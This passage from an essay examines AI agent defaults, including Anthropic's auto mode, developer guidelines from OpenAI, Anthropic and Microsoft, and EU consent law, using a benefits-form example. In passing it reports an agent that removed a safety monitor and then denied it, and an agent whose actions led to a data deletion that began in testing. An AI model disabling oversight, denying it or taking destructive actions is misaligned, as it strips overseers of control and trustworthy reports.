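But keeping explicit choices does little to protect people who liked the old default. Someone who wanted to approve every action had no reason to select manual approval, because she already had it. Her settings looked the same as those of a user who had never thought about approvals, and Anthropic moved both to auto mode. She saw a notice, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that people often keep a default after learning about it. Anthropic could have asked everyone once, as it did with users who had chosen another mode.

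The best argument for moving users to auto mode is that many had already abandoned manual approval, often for something riskier. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let at least some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Manual approval does badly under Thaler and Sunstein's rule of minimizing opt-outs, because so many people go out of their way to avoid it. Auto mode is probably safer for people who would otherwise have turned off the checks, and possibly worse for careful reviewers. Average results can hide this difference, as they did when automatic enrollment raised some employees' savings and lowered others'.

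Anthropic also benefits commercially when people trust its agent with longer tasks. The same announcement promotes auto mode by reporting that Team and Enterprise users who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes, but people who adopted it early may have been more productive anyway.

The change affected clarifying questions as well as permission prompts. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", unless the user's instructions explicitly depend on them. The evidence for auto mode is about dangerous commands and doesn't show that users want fewer questions about their goals. A check for dangerous actions wouldn't stop an agent from entering a 5 percent contribution for someone who wanted 6. The February figures on how often Claude asks predate auto mode, so they may not describe Claude's current behavior.

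In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's (2026) release notes for Claude Science, its research app, listed the change to that app on October 21, with instructions for turning it off. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the main Claude apps had no entry for the change in October or early November. Few people read release notes, and users may have seen a notice on screen, but the omission makes the change harder to look up later.

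The extension also applies the default in areas that most of the evidence doesn't cover. Anthropic notes that the data in its August announcement are specific to Claude Code. According to the February study, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the output before releasing it. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so users may be slower to notice that they should step in. For example, an employee who doesn't understand her employer's match could watch an agent fill in her benefits forms and see no reason to interrupt.

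## What developers' guidelines and the law say

Auto mode is a setting in particular products, but Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave everywhere, including when a model should ask and when it may decide for itself. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, which describe intended behavior and aren't evidence of how agents actually behave. Laws limit what websites, employers and developers may do with a person's choices, regardless of how a model was trained.

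### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company built it around five values and treats the first, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. An empty field on a benefits form is a small example.

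**Unstated goals.** *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two errors. A model can follow only the user's literal words, which is least useful where she failed to foresee something, or it can privately decide what she "really" wants and so replace her judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model may raise facts she has overlooked and help her reflect, but may not treat its prediction of her eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made." If an agent expects that the new employee would settle on 6 percent once she understood the employer match, it should explain the match rather than enter 6 percent as if she had chosen it.

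**Clarifying questions.** Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive (Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). In OpenAI's example, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with her before paying one whose bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, which is true of this one. The rule also leaves open whether to disclose the assumption or ask. The choice matters a great deal when an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket, because the user can't undo the purchase if she learns of the assumption afterward.

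**Personal information.** Cornelißen describes several rules that bear on personalized defaults. A model shouldn't use a fact about the user merely because the fact is available, or treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. A user who once asked for a paper copy of a letter doesn't necessarily want paper statements. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. That rule would rule out the $601 seat in Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment, since the user had asked for the most affordable flight.

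According to Mowshowitz, the model should usually work what it knows about the user into its answer silently or naturally. Cornelißen notes that if the user asks how it used that information, it must answer fully and accurately. But a user who doesn't realize that an agent tailored a choice to her has no reason to ask.

**Scope and side effects.** OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize two principles that the company added for agents in September 2025. The model may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement about permitted actions, subgoals and costs, like a consultant under a contract. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones.

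The 2026 version moved the principle on side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level. Mowshowitz regrets the change. In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) defined user-level rules as defaults that users or developers can explicitly override. A user might reasonably want an agent to delete old files without reporting each one. But if the 2025 definition still applies, a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models could also switch the principle off, and its interests may differ from its customers'. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus thought the move changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do.

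A new root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The PocketOS deletion shows why this is sensible. An agent running on a Claude model caused the deletion, which began in a test environment.

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI committed not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found these "red lines" unchanged in 2026. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment covers OpenAI's own intentions, but a travel company that uses the same model in its booking assistant has an incentive to favor bookings that earn it a commission.

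### The "interactive" setting in the 2024 draft

OpenAI began with a simpler rule for when to ask. The first draft of the Spec (OpenAI, 2024) proposed a setting called "interactive", which was on by default. With it on, the model was to assume it was talking to a person in real time and ask a clarifying question when a request was notably unclear. If the setting was off, the output was presumably going to another program, so the model was to answer without asking. Mowshowitz's earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists clarifying questions and the separate needs of chat and programmatic use among the draft's default behaviors. By October 2025, the Spec no longer included the "interactive" setting.

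The setting was predictable, since a developer knew whether the agent would ask questions. But it allowed for only two cases, a user who was present and a user who was absent. An employee who starts an agent on her benefits forms and then goes into a meeting fits neither, because she can't answer now but could in an hour. The agent could fill in the routine fields in the meantime.

The newer rule can handle her case because it depends on what is at stake rather than on whether she is at her desk. It is also harder for the model to follow, because the model has to recognize that a matter is sensitive or expensive. The agents in the UnderspecBench tests took little account of the stakes.

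### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's guideline

Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally." For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Rewriting an essay's content would be too liberal if the user asked for help with its flow, because they probably don't want the argument changed.

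Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. On the benefits forms, an agent asked to change the address for pension statements could mention that the main personnel record also has the old address, but leave that record unchanged. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask. Anthropic, like OpenAI, warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

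The constitution also has Claude respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and purview. Claude may voice concerns, but should then do as she wishes. An agent that thinks 2 percent is too little to save can therefore tell her so before entering 2 percent. It can't enter 5 percent for her own good, which Hausman would call paternalist.

Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. Claude should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action. This guidance is more specific than OpenAI's rule about timing, and it comes close to a policy of stating assumptions and asking only when the user couldn't undo the choice.

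Claude may let a person rely on it if she would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The answer changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. An agent told to "just pick a sensible rate" would usually pass this test by picking one. But the second exception lets the model hold back for the user's own good when she hasn't asked it to, and Sunstein's objection to forcing people to choose applies there. OpenAI's value of "human agency" could also let a model hold back in this way. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is not always what a busy person wants from an agent.

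Anthropic's rule on manipulation resembles the definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Claude may not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An agent that picked a costly fund because the user never checks that page would break the rule and show the warning sign. The warning sign is less helpful when an agent is comfortable disclosing its choice, because a disclosed default can still steer people.

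Microsoft's advice is older and much shorter. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 design guidelines. Under the tenth, a system that is uncertain about a user's goals should clarify them or scale back its service. Horvitz co-wrote the paper, and his LookOut program already scaled back its help in this way. The guideline is written for product designers, not for models. It is separate from the rulebook that Microsoft published for its own AI in September 2026, which Constantin mentions.

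### The benefits forms under each document

None of these documents discusses benefits forms, so the table shows how their general rules would apply when a user asks an agent to fill in the forms and says nothing else.

| Field | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate | State the assumption or ask, because the matter is unclear and costly | Her decision; ask, or make the choice clear and reversible | Ask, or leave the field to her |
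| Beneficiary | State the assumption or ask, because the matter is sensitive | Her decision; ask if there is real doubt | Ask if unsure; otherwise no objection to choosing |
| Email or paper | Choosing is acceptable | Choosing is acceptable | Choosing is acceptable if fairly sure |
| Data sharing | Act only with her explicit or implicit agreement | Stay within what she has authorized | No answer if the agent is confident |

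The documents agree most about the contribution rate, since all of them weigh against assuming one silently. They don't help with a user who has no rate in mind. Microsoft's guideline presupposes that the user has a goal the system could discover by asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow the model to help her think, but neither company's document specifies whether to show her 5 percent before or after she has thought.

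OpenAI's rules address a problem with the beneficiary field that the cost formula leaves out. Information that belongs in a private reply may not belong in a document that other people read. In OpenAI's example, which Cornelißen recounts, a woman once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Similarly, an agent that found a partner's name in the employee's email and entered it on the form would tell her employer whom she lives with. Even if the name is right, she may have preferred to send that form to the pension plan herself.

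Under US law, a married employee in most workplace pension plans can't leave the money to anyone but her spouse unless the spouse consents in writing before a notary or a plan representative. The employee can't authorize an agent to skip that step.

The documents differ most on data sharing. Microsoft's guideline depends on uncertainty about the user's goals, so it gives an agent that is 99 percent sure the user would agree no reason to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic also require authorization, which is the right kind of rule here. But "implicit" agreement is a loose standard, because a developer could argue that asking an agent to complete a form implies agreement to everything on it.

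Models fall short of these prescriptions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin adds that a week before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A product's settings can also conflict with its developer's general guidelines. A user who gets fewer clarifying questions in auto mode can't tell whether Claude found no real ambiguity or followed the setting.

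### Consent and boxes that are already ticked

EU law is firmer about the data-sharing box. Suppose the employee works in the EU, and the plan needs her consent to pass her details to the partner company. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's preamble excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as forms of consent.

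The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a pre-ticked consent box in 2019, in a case about Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. People entering the lottery had to untick the box to refuse cookies that would track their browsing for advertising. The Court held that those who left it ticked had not validly consented. They might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed it, so nobody could establish objectively what they wanted. Similarly, payroll records don't show whether employees who keep a default contribution rate want that rate.

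Planet49 also relied on the button that people pressed to enter the lottery. The Court rejected this too, because consent has to relate specifically to the use of data in question, so pressing a button to enter a lottery doesn't count as agreeing to cookies.

If the benefits site has already ticked the box and the agent leaves it ticked, the plan has no valid consent under this ruling. The plan could still share the data, and the employee would have to find out before she could complain.

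An agent that ticks an empty box is a harder case, because the site now has a record of an affirmative action. The closest ruling is probably *Orange Romania* (2020), in which a phone company relied on contracts stating that customers had agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents. Its sales staff had ticked the box for this before the customers signed. The Court held that a contract signed in those circumstances could not by itself prove consent.

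Orange's staff worked for the company that wanted the consent, while the employee's agent works for her. How much this matters depends on what she told it:

- If she said "let them share my data with the partner company" and understood what that involved, her instruction is itself a clear statement, and the agent merely delivers it.
- If she said "fill in my benefits forms", the reasoning in *Planet49* suggests that her instruction is too general to count as consent to data sharing.
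- If the agent ticked the box because she had agreed to similar requests before, the site has a tick but she has made no statement about this one.

These are inferences, since neither ruling concerned a person's own software. The GDPR also requires the company to be able to show that the person consented. A box ticked by an agent looks the same as one ticked by a human, so a careful company might ask the employee to confirm separately before sharing anything.

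In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring many websites to accept a person's consent or refusal through automated, machine-readable signals, though only for cookies and similar access to people's devices. The person would set her preference once, and her browser would report it to each site. An agent could do the same with a preference she has stated. Guessing her preference would be very different, but a website that receives only the signal might not be able to tell whether the agent had guessed.

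### Privacy by default

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data must ensure that, by default, it uses only the data necessary for each specific purpose. In 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the company had made children's accounts public by default.

The benefits site should therefore leave optional data sharing off. An agent that turns it on without asking removes a protection that the law requires the site to provide. Article 25 binds the companies in charge of the data and places no duty on the employee, so she would lose the protection even if the site complied fully.

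If the agent's developer decides how the agent uses her email, Article 25 applies to that use as well, and the agent should by default read only what it needs for the forms. For example, it could search for her partner's date of birth without going through her whole inbox. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a similar law, said in a January 2026 report on agents that organizations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy.

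This requirement conflicts with the case for personalized defaults. To guess a contribution rate well, an agent would need to know the employee's debts, her rent and her partner's savings. Asking her for the rate gets the same result and reveals only one number. The cost formula counted only the time a question takes, but guessing also reduces her privacy, so asking can be the less intrusive choice. She could still decide to give the agent access to her bank statements, as long as that access is off by default.

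### Preselected extra payments

Under Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must obtain the consumer's express consent to any payment beyond the price of the main product or service. If the trader instead inferred consent from a default option that the consumer had to reject to avoid paying, the consumer is entitled to a refund of the extra payment.

Suppose the employee asks an agent to buy a train ticket, and the site has preselected a flexible-refund option for €8. If the agent leaves it selected, she should be able to reclaim the €8, because the trader inferred her consent from a default. This should hold even if a capable agent examined the page for her, because Article 22 concerns how the trader obtained consent and penalizes the use of preselected boxes. The protection could matter a lot to people who use agents, since the AI shoppers tested by Kaltenpoth and colleagues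 took the preselected product almost every time.

Now suppose the site leaves the option unselected, and the agent adds it because the employee often changes her plans. The trader hasn't used a default, and it can reasonably argue that her representative made an express choice. She could reply that she never consented herself. If that argument fails, Article 22 gives her no refund, and she would have to pursue the agent's developer under some other rule. She might therefore be able to recover the unwanted €8 if the website had selected the option, but not if her own agent had. Developers can prevent this problem by having agents decline optional payments unless the user has asked for them.

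The gap matters more if the developer earns a commission on extras. The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, but the ban covers techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that adds €8 to a train ticket is unlikely to meet that threshold for any one customer, even if it adds the charge for millions of them.
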